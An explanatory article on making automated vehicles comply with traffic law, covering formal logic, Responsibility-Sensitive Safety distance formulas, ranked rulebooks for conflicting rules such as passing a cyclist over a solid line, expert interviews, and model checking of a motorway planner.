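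Large language models can draft a candidate formula from a sentence of law in seconds, but checking it is harder. If a model translated the distance rule but left out P(¬cut_in), which picks out the start of the cut-in, the formula would still be valid and look almost the same. However, the three-second grace period would run from the end of the cut-in instead of the start. In the seven-second drive, the other car was still cutting in at second 2, so second 5 would fall within the grace period and the drive would pass. A reviewer could catch the mistake by running the formula on that drive, if she already knew that the drive should fail. Even a model that made no such mistakes would need a source for the three-second figure.

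### Prakken's objections

In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, Henry Prakken, who works on computer models of legal reasoning, examines how far this approach can go, using Dutch traffic law as his case study. That law is fairly short, stable and precise, and he thinks logic can represent most of its structure. He also argues that designers need a formal version of the law whatever kind of planner they build, because the right behaviour often depends on how several rules interact, and people can't work that out reliably from the text.

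His first objection concerns what lawyers call open texture, where a term's meaning depends on the circumstances in ways that nobody can list beforehand. Dutch drivers must keep to the right "as much as possible", which means as far as is reasonable in the traffic around them. A general ban on causing danger or impeding traffic can override all the specific rules. How much care a driver owes can even depend on the city. A Dutch court once remarked that it isn't unusual for cyclists in Amsterdam to ride without lights in the dark.

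Prakken himself replies in part that a manufacturer doesn't need the full legal meaning of a vague term, only a policy that keeps the car compliant. If the law might require any distance between 25 and 35 metres, a car that always keeps 40 metres complies whichever distance is correct. He suggests that government and industry agree on such policies as standards, which would also mean that whoever fills in the table of parameters no longer makes that choice.

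This works well for following distances, but caution isn't always lawful. Police in California stopped one of Google's self-driving cars for doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue of traffic behind it. Google had capped its speed at 25 mph for safety. When the law forbids both endangering people and holding them up, leaving a wider margin against breaking one rule narrows the margin against breaking the other. In some situations, there may be no setting that complies with every interpretation of both rules.

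Prakken's second objection is that a formal rule can include any exception its writers thought of, but a computer applying the rule can't detect when a new situation calls for another. Westhofen and colleagues' undecided category helps only when there is time to ask a lawyer, as there is after a simulation but not on the road.

Prakken also doubts that checking beforehand can guarantee lawful behaviour in a complex environment, because nobody can predict all the inputs that the system will receive. Model checking avoids part of this problem, because engineers only have to describe the range of inputs that could occur, and the check then covers the whole range. If the model lets other cars brake as hard as is physically possible, for instance, the check covers any amount of hard braking. But if the model has no police officers in it, the check doesn't cover an officer waving traffic through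 a red light, and Prakken's point holds for anything else the model omits. Running the same rules as a monitor in the car can catch some of what the model left out.

The hardest objection to answer is that good drivers don't always obey the rules. They pass a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden if nothing is coming, or drive slightly over the limit when the cars around them are doing the same. Prakken concludes that the law should guide an automated car's behaviour without governing it completely. A planner verified to satisfy every formula at all times would wait behind a lorry that had broken down there until someone towed it away. Engineers could keep adding exceptions for such cases, or they could accept that the car will sometimes break a rule and specify in advance which rules it may break and for what purpose.

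## What does a proof of safe distance establish?

Maierhofer and colleagues' distance rule for German motorways relies on a minimum gap. Someone has to calculate that gap and, as Rizaldi's 5-metre example shows, justify it. The best-known way to do so is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas by Mobileye's researchers.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin their 2017 paper on RSS by arguing that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars, can't stop them from driving into it, and it could avoid that position only by staying parked. The researchers therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash and that allows for reasonable mistakes by others. They base this aim on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt someone. They want an interpretation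 of that duty that matches how people judge driving, doesn't make the car so timid that it blocks traffic, and is precise enough for engineers to prove that a car complies.

RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. A driver should not hit the car in front, and she should not cut in recklessly. She should treat right of way as given by others, so a green light doesn't entitle her to hit a car stuck in the junction. She should take care where her view is blocked. She must avoid a crash if she can do so without causing another.

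### How far back is far enough?

For the first rule, the worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and may be accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes too, and both cars stop.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v_r, v_f | Speeds of the rear and front cars |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car |
| a | Hardest the rear car may accelerate before it responds |
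| b_min | Least braking the rear car will then apply |
| b_max | Hardest the front car will brake |

A car that brakes steadily at b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so the front car travels v_f²/(2·b_max). While it responds, the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and speeds up to v_r + ρ·a. It then needs another (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) to stop. The gap at the start must cover the difference:

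d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The last column below is calculated for cars 5 metres long, all following at exactly the safe distance.

| b_min (m/s²) | Rear car travels (metres) | Front car travels (metres) | Safe distance (metres) | Time gap (seconds) | Cars per lane per hour |
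|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 139 | 56 | 83 | 2.8 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 98 | 56 | 42 | 1.4 | 2,300 |
| 8 | 77 | 56 | 21 | 0.7 | 4,100 |

The familiar two-second rule gives 60 metres, which is too little for the first row and more than enough for the other two.

The same car could appear in any row, because its designers choose b_min, the braking they commit it to, and can set it below what its brakes allow. If they choose 8, the road carries more than three times as many cars as it does at 4. But the car must then brake at emergency strength whenever the gap falls short, which it may be unable to do on a wet road.

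The other parameters involve the same choice between safety and traffic flow. With b_min at 6, each extra tenth of a second of response time adds nearly 5 metres to the safe distance. *SafeCast* (2025), which builds RSS into software that predicts other vehicles' movements, uses 0.8 seconds for motorways. That would raise the safe distance from 42 metres to 56. As b_max increases, the last term shrinks and the safe distance grows towards 98 metres, the distance needed if the car ahead were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that nobody could drive normally at such distances and want regulators to set reasonable values.

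If b_max is set too low, keeping the prescribed distance may not prevent a collision. Suppose the rear car stays 42 metres back on the assumption that b_max is 8, but the front car brakes at 10, the figure the RSS paper uses elsewhere for a car's braking power. In the worst case, the rear car hits the front car at about 42 km/h.

### The proof and its assumptions

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when two cars are closer than the safe distance both lengthways and sideways. The cars must then make a proper response, which depends on the distance that became unsafe last. If one car was following another, the rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again. If the cars were side by side and one drifted towards the other, the drifting car must stop moving sideways. The other car doesn't have to brake if it wasn't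 drifting.

The proof that a rear car following these rules never hits the car in front works by induction, from one safe moment to the next:

1. A car may not set off in a dangerous situation, so it starts at a safe distance.
2. The gap can't fall to zero without first falling below the safe distance, so there is no collision while the situation stays safe.
3. At the moment when the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the worst case. If the rear car responds properly from then on, it won't reach the front car.
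4. The response ends when the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car must wait until the gap is safe before it moves, and the argument then starts again from step 2.

The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) check uses only current speeds and distances, so a car never has to predict what nearby vehicles will do. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method's logic, identifies this as the method's crucial feature. It also makes RSS practical as a runtime monitor, software that checks rules while the vehicle drives. In the design examined in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the ordinary planner drives until the RSS condition fails. A simpler controller then carries out the proper response and returns control to the planner once the condition holds with some margin.

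In traffic, the car works out its response to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit. This works only because the definitions never require conflicting responses to two neighbours. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, that rule could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues omitted such a rule partly for this reason.

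The result for following another car depends on these assumptions:

- The front car never brakes harder than b_max and never rolls backwards.
- The rear car responds within ρ and doesn't accelerate by more than a before then.
- The rear car can then brake at b_min or harder, whatever the state of the road and its brakes.
- b_min is no greater than b_max.
- The world model includes the front car, with the right distance and speed.

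*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that nobody can guarantee even the first rule if the perception software misses the car ahead. The theorem applies only to cars that follow the rules, so engineers still have to show that a particular car follows them.

### Can a blameless car still crash?

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to make the proper response. If everyone responds properly and the assumptions hold, there are no crashes, a result RSS calls "utopia". *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect every driver to comply exactly at all times, but uses RSS to label each party's actions in a simulated crash as proper or improper. On real roads, the proof supports the narrower claim that a car that complies with RSS won't be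 responsible for a crash.

An example in the RSS paper shows how much the two claims can differ. A car is following another at the safe distance when the car in front swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary vehicle. Under RSS, the following car could assume that the one in front was keeping its own safe distance from whatever was ahead, since motorway traffic couldn't flow otherwise. Using the values in the middle row above, suppose the stationary vehicle comes into view 42 metres ahead. The following car responds in half a second, brakes at 6 m/s² and still hits it at about 87 km/h. The following car isn't responsible. The driver who swerved behaved improperly but wasn't in the crash, and according to the paper, it is unclear whether she can be blamed for it.

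RSS also lets a car approaching a crossing assume that a pedestrian waiting at a red light will stay on the pavement, so the car can keep its normal speed. It must brake if she steps out while it still has room to stop, but under RSS it is not responsible for hitting her if she steps out too late for that. A careful human driver might slow down anyway if the pedestrian were a child looking the other way.

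The fifth rule, on avoiding crashes, reduces the number of such cases. When another road user fails to respond properly, the car must brake or swerve to avoid a collision if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. That condition prevents one evasive manoeuvre from causing a second crash, but it can make a helpful act count as improper. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) criticises RSS because it can assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle's departure from the proper response benefits other road users. For instance, a car might move too close to the vehicle beside it to give a fallen cyclist more room.

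Responsibility also depends on the parameters. In the 42 km/h collision above, b_max was 8 and the front car braked at 10. The front car therefore broke the rules and is responsible for being hit from behind, even if its driver was braking for a child. If the regulator had set b_max at 10, the rear car would have had to keep 53 metres away, and at 42 metres it would have been at fault. Mobileye's stated goal for the planner is "zero events", meaning that the car never causes a crash. Achieving that would be valuable, but the count leaves out crashes in which someone else exceeded the assumed limits, so a regulator would also need the total number of crashes, whoever was to blame.

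### Ice, hills and better brakes

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) accept the physics behind RSS but question whether a car can determine the values RSS needs. Weast worked at Intel, which funded the research and owned Mobileye, the company that developed RSS.

Braking depends on the grip between tyres and road, which varies from one patch of road to the next. A front car might brake on a strip that traffic has cleared of snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice. In a bend, grip that the tyres use for turning isn't available for braking. On a 10 per cent descent, gravity reduces braking by about 1 m/s², which raises the 42 metres in the example to about 50 if both cars are on the slope, and to 58 if the front car has already reached level ground.

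Even carefully chosen values can fail. Most cars aren't designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but new tyres or a brake upgrade may allow some to exceed that, and a car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could stop it. Brakes can overheat halfway through a stop. Koopman and colleagues also cite a lorry that overturned and spilled slime eels across a highway. Sensor readings contain errors too, and a run of bad readings is always possible, however unlikely.

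Assuming the worst about everything would make the safe distance much longer. Koopman and colleagues give figures for two cars travelling at 25 metres a second (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g, the safe distance is 40.5 metres. If the rear car might be on ice and able to brake at only 0.05 g, the distance is 695 metres, and a car that always allowed for ice would have to leave that gap even on a dry summer road.

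They also found that the original formula misses a class of collision that can occur when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose a car is following a lorry, both at 30 metres a second, and the car brakes at 8 m/s² while the lorry can manage only 5. With ρ and a as before, the original formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the car would come to rest well behind the lorry's stopping point. But with no gap between them, the two would collide partway through the braking. The gap shrinks by 1 metre during the response time and by another 2.7 metres before the speeds match, so the corrected formula requires 3.7 metres. The original proof is correct because it assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. But that condition appears only in the proof and not in the statement of the result, so a programmer who copied the formula could easily miss it.

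The RSS paper partly anticipates the objection about grip by allowing different parameters for wet, icy and snowy roads. Koopman and colleagues extend this by dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many small regions, which they call micro-ODDs, such as flat dry road or a steep hill that may have ice. Each has its own braking limits, safe distance and proof. The car estimates which region it is in and switches between them. It might switch to a cautious region before reaching a bridge in near-freezing weather, or slow right down when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may follow.

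The authors argue that this separates what engineers can prove, which is safety within a region, from what they can only estimate, which is whether the car has picked the right region, though they admit that it might look like just moving the uncertainty. The separation seems an improvement, because an authority could accept the proof and then ask how often the car picks the wrong region. But the authors leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work, and the danger lies in the switching. A car that detects ice only when it is already 42 metres behind another has no time to create a gap of several hundred metres.

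### RSS in simulation

*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from 2020, provides one of the clearer numerical tests. Its authors had a standard car-following program drive through simulated traffic with an RSS safeguard that could only brake. They used accelerated testing, which packs risky encounters into fewer kilometres, and compared RSS with a safeguard of their own. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports these results:

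| | RSS safeguard | Authors' own safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven (km) | 7,192.6 | 7,205.7 |
| Collisions | 61 | 54 |
| Hard braking per 1,000 km | 92.6 | 58.3 |
| Estimated collisions per million km of ordinary driving | 8.0 | 4.8 |

The 61 collisions show that a car with an RSS safeguard can still crash. They don't disprove the theorem, since another vehicle may have cut in or broken the assumed limits. The difference in hard braking suggests that RSS intervenes more often than necessary, though the comparison comes from the rival method's designers.

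*The Safety Shell* (2023), which also promotes a rival design, found a similar lack of flexibility. In its simulated tests, the car had to brake at 8 m/s² when RSS intervened, and it could not continue its journey if an object stayed ahead of it. The paper's own three-channel design needed such hard braking in only one test, at speeds above 10 m/s.

RSS can also be used to evaluate other parts of a vehicle. *COLA* (2023) studied occasional long computing delays in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, and counted how often the simulated cars came closer to others than the RSS distance. Reducing the delays cut these violations by 72.7 per cent in Apollo and 47.3 per cent in Autoware. This fits the RSS formula, which requires a longer gap when a car responds more slowly.

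All these figures come from simulations. Koopman and colleagues report that Mobileye's test fleet was using RSS in 2019, but they give no crash or braking figures from it.

### Who chooses the numbers?

IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the international engineers' association IEEE, is the closest thing to an agreed answer. Weast chaired the group that wrote it until a Waymo employee became acting chair in 2022, according to an IEEE status report (2022).

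The IEEE 2846 standard lists the minimum assumptions that an automated vehicle's safety model must make about what other road users might reasonably do. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), these assumptions cover how pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles move in a set of common driving scenarios. For a car following another, the relevant assumption is a limit on how hard the front car might brake. The standard doesn't require developers to use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and several other safety models can work with the same assumptions.

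It also leaves the choice of values to others. Two manufacturers could both make the assumption about braking but set the limit differently, one at 8 m/s² and the other at 10. In the example above, the second manufacturer's car would stay 11 metres further back. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, offers methods for choosing these values, validating them and updating them as a scene changes. IEEE's working group warns that following this guidance doesn't guarantee the safety of the overall system. In 2025 IEEE approved an amendment to the main standard. IEEE (2024) had described the amendment as adding scenarios and types of road user.

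Mobileye has revised its own case over the same period. The 2017 paper aimed for a death rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) instead requires an overall failure rate no higher than that of human drivers and the elimination of unreasonable risk. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want the company providing the system to disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. Disclosure is easier to achieve than agreement among regulators, but a company could still disclose a poorly chosen value of b_max. The requirement to eliminate unreasonable risk addresses the weakness of crash averages that Waymo's school-bus violations exposed.

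RSS remains in use in 2026. Mobileye's *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* names it as one of the company's two key safety frameworks, along with a design in which an independent "Guardian" layer monitors every driving decision. Researchers are also adapting it. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to driving functions that run outside the vehicle. *ScenePilot* (2026) generates difficult test scenarios by replacing RSS distances with shorter ones based on physical limits. RSS distances are deliberately cautious, which is desirable for a car on the road but excludes many of the near misses that testers want to study.

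In March 2026 the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system as conforming to EU requirements, according to Mobileye (2026). The auditors spent a year reviewing the company's processes, policies and division of responsibilities. Such an audit can show that Mobileye has an orderly way of choosing b_max, but it doesn't establish whether the value should be 8 or 10.

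## What should the vehicle do when rules conflict?

The rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) don't conflict, partly because Mobileye's researchers left out a rule that could have conflicted with the others. Traffic laws, however, can conflict even in ordinary situations, such as passing a slow cyclist.

### A cyclist and a solid line

Suppose an automated car catches up with a cyclist riding at 15 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit. The law forbids crossing the solid centre line, passing a cyclist with a gap of less than 1.5 metres, and holding up traffic. Several cars are queuing behind. The oncoming lane is empty, and the solid line continues for another 600 metres.

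The lane is 3.3 metres wide, the car is 1.9 metres wide, and the cyclist's outer elbow is 1 metre from the kerb. To pass her with the full 1.5-metre gap, the car needs 1 + 1.5 + 1.9 = 4.4 metres, which puts it 1.1 metres over the line. If it stays in its lane, the gap is 0.4 metres, which is 1.1 metres too small. A path in between breaks both rules, but each by less. If the car waits behind her until the line ends, the 600 metres take 144 seconds instead of 43, delaying the queue by about 100 seconds.

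Every option therefore breaks a rule. A court might well excuse the delay, since the car has no lawful way past. But the planner still needs a rule that counts delay against an option, or the car would also keep waiting behind a broken-down lorry. A check that only returns pass or fail can't help the planner choose, because every option fails.

### How a rulebook ranks the options

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, proposed a way to choose among such options. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. A rulebook is a set of formal behavioural rules with an order of priority among them. Each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome, with zero meaning full compliance and higher numbers meaning worse violations.

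The scores determine how the car behaves once it can't comply with a rule. If a speed-limit rule gives a score of 1 for any speeding, a car that has to speed for a moment doesn't improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues prefer to score the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body, so that a car that can no longer avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can.

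Here are invented scores for the cyclist example:

| Path | Collision (impact speed, km/h) | Passing gap (metres short) | Solid line (metres over) | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

The planner compares paths two at a time. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, x scores better on some higher-ranked rule. When every rule has its own rank, this is the same as going through the rules from highest to lowest and discarding, at each rule, any path that scores worse than the best one left.

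Suppose the order is collision, passing gap, solid line, delay. All three paths tie on collision. Squeezing past drops out on the passing gap, and crossing drops out on the solid line, so the car waits. If delay and the solid line swap places, waiting drops out before anyone considers the line, and the car crosses it. A third order produces the third result:

| Order of rules, most important first | Chosen path |
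|---|---|
| Collision, passing gap, solid line, delay | Wait |
| Collision, passing gap, delay, solid line | Cross the line |
| Collision, solid line, delay, passing gap | Squeeze past |

The scores are the same in all three rows, so the order alone determines whether the cyclist has 1.5 metres of space or 0.4. The nuTonomy planner showed a similar reversal when it had to pass a stationary vehicle. Its path crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked above lane keeping, but it stayed in the lane and passed too close when the ranks were reversed.

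The vehicle's choice can also change while the order of the rules stays the same. If an oncoming car appears, crossing the line gets a high collision score, so the vehicle rules out that option first. Under the order in the middle row, the vehicle then waits.

A rulebook permits justified rule-breaking by ranking its rules. Censi and colleagues describe a car that can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a double solid line. It may cross because the rule against collisions ranks higher, so engineers don't have to write an exception to the line rule for each kind of obstacle.

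However, a strict order allows no trade-offs between ranks. Under the order in the top row, the car would wait behind the cyclist for an hour rather than put a wheel one centimetre over the line. The problem would be more serious if the collision score were a probability. The table gives all three paths a collision score of zero, but the probability of a collision when pulling into the oncoming lane is never exactly zero. Waiting might score slightly lower, and with collision at the top, that tiny difference would outweigh everything below it. Engineers can avoid this by scoring any risk below a tolerable level as zero, but someone has to set that level, and it may affect the car's behaviour more than the order does.

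### What if two rules are not ranked?

A rulebook may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Suppose collision ranks first and the passing gap second, but the solid line and delay are not ranked against each other. Waiting and crossing the line both beat squeezing past because they do better on the passing gap. Neither beats the other, because waiting does worse on delay, crossing does worse on the solid line, and no higher-ranked rule separates them. The rulebook therefore forbids squeezing past and permits either waiting or crossing.

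Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a specification should fix only what matters and leave the rest to the manufacturer. The planner must still act, so the manufacturer has to settle the question. It can rank the two rules, or give them equal rank and combine them into one penalty score. If it adds the metres over the line to 0.02 times the seconds of delay, waiting scores 2 and crossing scores 1.1, so the car crosses. With a factor of 0.01, waiting scores 1 and the car waits. The car's choice changes at a factor of 0.011, where one metre over the line counts as much as about 91 seconds of delay. This factor determines whether the car obeys the solid line, but few people would notice it in a planner's settings.

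Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change never reverse a strict preference that the rulebook already expresses: ranking two unranked rules, combining rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. An authority could therefore publish a short rulebook and let manufacturers make only these changes. A new rule added anywhere else might overturn the authority's choices.

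### What would experts have the car do?

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) used almost the same situation in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, a study of how experts reason about automated driving. They contacted 35 experts and interviewed the 18 who agreed, 12 from academia and 6 from industry. All but one worked in the Netherlands, the United States or the United Kingdom.

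The interviewers first asked experts what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons, including safety, compliance with the law, fairness, comfort and efficiency. They then showed a video of an automated car behind a cyclist travelling at half the car's speed. The road had solid double yellow lines, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting to get to. They asked the experts to predict what would happen next and explain why.

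Those who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Many who expected it to overtake thought the human driver would take over to do it, which isn't possible in a driverless taxi. Some experts also volunteered what the car *should* do. At least six thought it should overtake, even across the double line. Only one expert, the only specialist in the legal aspects of automated vehicles, thought it should follow the cyclist.

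These numbers don't measure support among the experts, because the interviewers asked for predictions and many experts never said what the car should do. The interviewers later asked everyone to rank three paths much like those in the table above, but the paper leaves those answers for future work. The sample also came partly from the researchers' own networks. Still, the study shows that people who know the field can consider breaking this rule reasonable. Several argued that staying behind the cyclist could itself create risk, by disrupting traffic or making her uncomfortable with a car close behind.

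Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. When strict compliance with the law conflicts with other legitimate values, such as comfort or efficiency, the car should do what is practical, provided this is fully safe. Compliance remains the default, and any departure needs a justification and firm limits.

This looks like a ranking, but the researchers doubt that a fixed ranking can work, because different experts gave the same reason, such as safety, both for staying behind the cyclist and for overtaking. Suryana concludes in his later dissertation that such reasons depend on context and don't behave like fixed values. A defender of rulebooks could reply that "safety" is too broad to be a rule. Engineers would have to split it into measurable quantities, such as the passing gap and the time spent close behind the cyclist, and could then rank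 those separately.

### When other road users respond

The table does not account for how other road users react, although a driver stuck in the queue may lose patience and try to overtake both the car and the cyclist. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) applies ranked rules to several vehicles that respond to one another. In a posetal game, each player judges outcomes by a partly ranked list of aims instead of a single score. The solutions are Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing only their own action.

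In this scheme, a regulator writes a guideline that ranks general legal concerns, such as avoiding collisions, and software uses it to rank the rules in each encounter. Manufacturers may add private aims and settle whatever the guideline leaves open, but may not reverse its priorities. Lercher and colleagues prove that such additions can remove equilibria but never create new ones. A manufacturer that prefers short journeys can therefore use that preference to choose among the outcomes the guideline allows, but not to make a forbidden one acceptable.

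The method can also expose contradictions. If one regulation ranks staying behind the solid line above avoiding delay and a later one reverses that ranking, the combined order contains a loop, so nobody can enforce both.

The tests involved ships, whose collision rules cover only two vessels at a time. A ship may have to hold its course for a vessel overtaking it while turning away from another that is crossing its path. In seven encounters with up to four vessels, the researchers showed that each rule violation was unavoidable, either because the ranked rules conflicted or because no available action could satisfy the rule. The same standard would be useful for cars, but the method assumes that every vessel follows a shared protocol, which a cyclist or an impatient driver won't do.

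### Who may set the order?

Developers already have to resolve such conflicts, whether or not they write down how. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, point out that a passenger may want the car to stop for pedestrians only when a collision is imminent, while a pedestrian may expect it to slow down early.

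One of nuTonomy's experiments shows why a manufacturer shouldn't settle every such question alone. The experimenters gave the planner false data showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close to avoid a crash. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When collisions that would be the car's own fault counted as worse than others, it stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with the vehicle driving the wrong way. There is a decent argument for not steering into someone who is driving properly. But this ranking also protects the manufacturer from liability, so the manufacturer is a poor judge of whether it is right.

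Censi and colleagues want national or global regulation to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after informed public debate. Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks* similarly offers the company's rules as a guide for regulators and leaves "driving style" to each manufacturer. Aptiv would benefit if regulators adopted its format, but dividing the decisions this way is sensible.

A regulator has the expertise to rank the rules and can revise the ranking faster than a legislature. But it usually can't excuse a car from a statute, so a car that crosses the line under an approved rulebook may still be breaking the law. A legislature can remove that conflict. One British expert in the interviews said UK law lets drivers cross the line to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph (16 km/h), which would cover the cyclist in the example.

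Existing law also ranks some rules. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* finds an implicit hierarchy in the UK Highway Code, in which a police officer's directions override temporary signs, and temporary signs override permanent ones. The Code also separates what drivers "must" do, which has legal backing, from what they "should" do, but this distinction is a poor guide to danger. If the solid line were a "must" and the passing gap only a "should", ranking the rules that way would forbid the car to cross the line but allow it to pass too close to the cyclist.

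Public consultation could correct such results, since anyone can look at the three paths and say which they prefer. But drivers outnumber cyclists in many places, so a simple majority might give too little weight to the person most at risk.

### Can people list the priorities in advance?

The main argument for explicit priorities, as for the numbers inside each rule, is that people can challenge them before anyone gets hurt. A cycling group could object to a priority order that lets cars squeeze past cyclists, and the authority could change it.

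Critics can answer that good judgement is hard to reduce to a list of rules. A driver might wait behind a wobbling child but pass a confident adult, and no table of four rules includes that difference. Engineers could add a rule for it, but the list would grow. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area, and Censi and colleagues estimate that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs to rank. Sorting them into a dozen groups, as the researchers propose, reduces this to 66 pairs of groups, but engineers would still have to resolve conflicts between rules in the same group.

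Exceptions also create sharp cutoffs. Under the British exception, a car may cross the line to pass a cyclist riding at 15 km/h but not one riding at 17, although the danger is almost the same. Human drivers treat such cutoffs loosely. An automated car can do so only if someone has ranked another rule above the rule against crossing the line.

Local custom is harder to write down than law. Censi and colleagues suggest learning some values from data on local driving, including the minimum clearance from obstacles, and argue that this can't compromise safety as long as the safety rules have the highest priority. That depends on what counts as a safety rule. If local drivers habitually pass cyclists at half a metre, a car that learns its clearance from them may do the same without breaking the rule against collisions. One of the interviewed experts proposed a better limit, arguing that cars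 should obey the law even where local drivers routinely ignore it.

A partial order leaves some room for judgement. Where the rulebook permits both waiting and crossing, a human driver would look at the cyclist and decide. In an automated car, the manufacturer's software decides, perhaps using preferences that it learned from recorded driving and that no one wrote down as rules.

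## Can the decision logic of a learned system be verified?

How far engineers can verify a planner that learns from recorded driving depends on which parts of its software they wrote and which they trained.

### Three designs

In the oldest design, engineers write the planner in an ordinary programming language, with explicit conditions for each manoeuvre. In the second, a neural network chooses the manoeuvre or path, but separate perception software gives it a world model of labelled objects. In the third, called end-to-end driving, a single network turns sensor readings directly into a path.

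| Design | What an examiner can inspect | What engineers can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written planner | The world model, the code and the chosen path | That a rule holds in every situation a model of the code and traffic can produce |
| Learned planner, separate perception | The world model and the chosen path, but not readable reasons for the choice | Limited properties of small networks, or rules that a separate checker enforces on the path |
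| One network from sensors to path | The sensor readings and the path | Mostly that small changes to the readings don't change the path |

An end-to-end network may contain something like a world model. But unless engineers train it to output one, an examiner has no list of objects to compare with the street, and so can't tell whether the car failed to detect a cyclist or detected her and overtook anyway.

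Leading developers publicly describe their systems in different ways. Tesla and the British company Wayve say they favour a single network. Waymo has described a system that it trains as a whole but that still produces an explicit picture of objects and roads. Mobileye says it keeps explicit safety formulas and a separate monitoring layer. These descriptions are general, and the software changes often, so outsiders can't tell how much hand-written code any of these cars contains in October 2026. Labels such as "end-to-end" can also mislead. Cruise's robotaxis had an "end-to-end deep learning-based prediction model", according to the investigation that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, but that model only predicted other road users' movements, and a separate planning system chose what the car did.

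### Model checking a planner during development

Engineers at Bosch, Volkswagen's software company Cariad and the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler applied model checking to a hand-written planner while their colleagues were still developing it. The planner was part of a motorway system, and the part they checked, which decides when to move into a faster lane, had more than 1,000 lines of code. The process had four steps:

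1. A program reads the planner's code and translates its logic into the language of a model checker.
2. The engineers connect it to a model of a three-lane motorway. Once a second, every other car may choose a new acceleration, from hard braking at 8 m/s² to speeding up at 6 m/s², and may start or abandon a lane change. The other cars may drive rudely, but they must always leave the automated car a way to avoid a crash by braking at once in its lane.
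3. The engineers state the property to check, which is that the automated car never runs into a car in front.
4. The model checker searches for a sequence of events that breaks the property. If it finds one, the engineers replay it in a simulator with the complete driving software, to make sure the fault is real.

The checker found two faults. One was that the planner tracked only one car ahead in each lane. In the first crash, that car was halfway out of the lane and pulling away, so the planner accelerated. A car further ahead, which the planner wasn't tracking, braked hard. Tracking any fixed number of cars wouldn't fully solve this, because a longer row of cars could move aside and reveal a stationary one.

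In the second crash, the automated car signalled a move into the empty middle lane and waited two seconds. Meanwhile, another car moved into the middle lane from the far side. The planner monitored only the neighbouring lane, so it didn't detect that car approaching.

The engineers acknowledge that ordinary testing could also have found both faults, though with much more effort. The model checker's advantage is that nobody had to think of these situations first.

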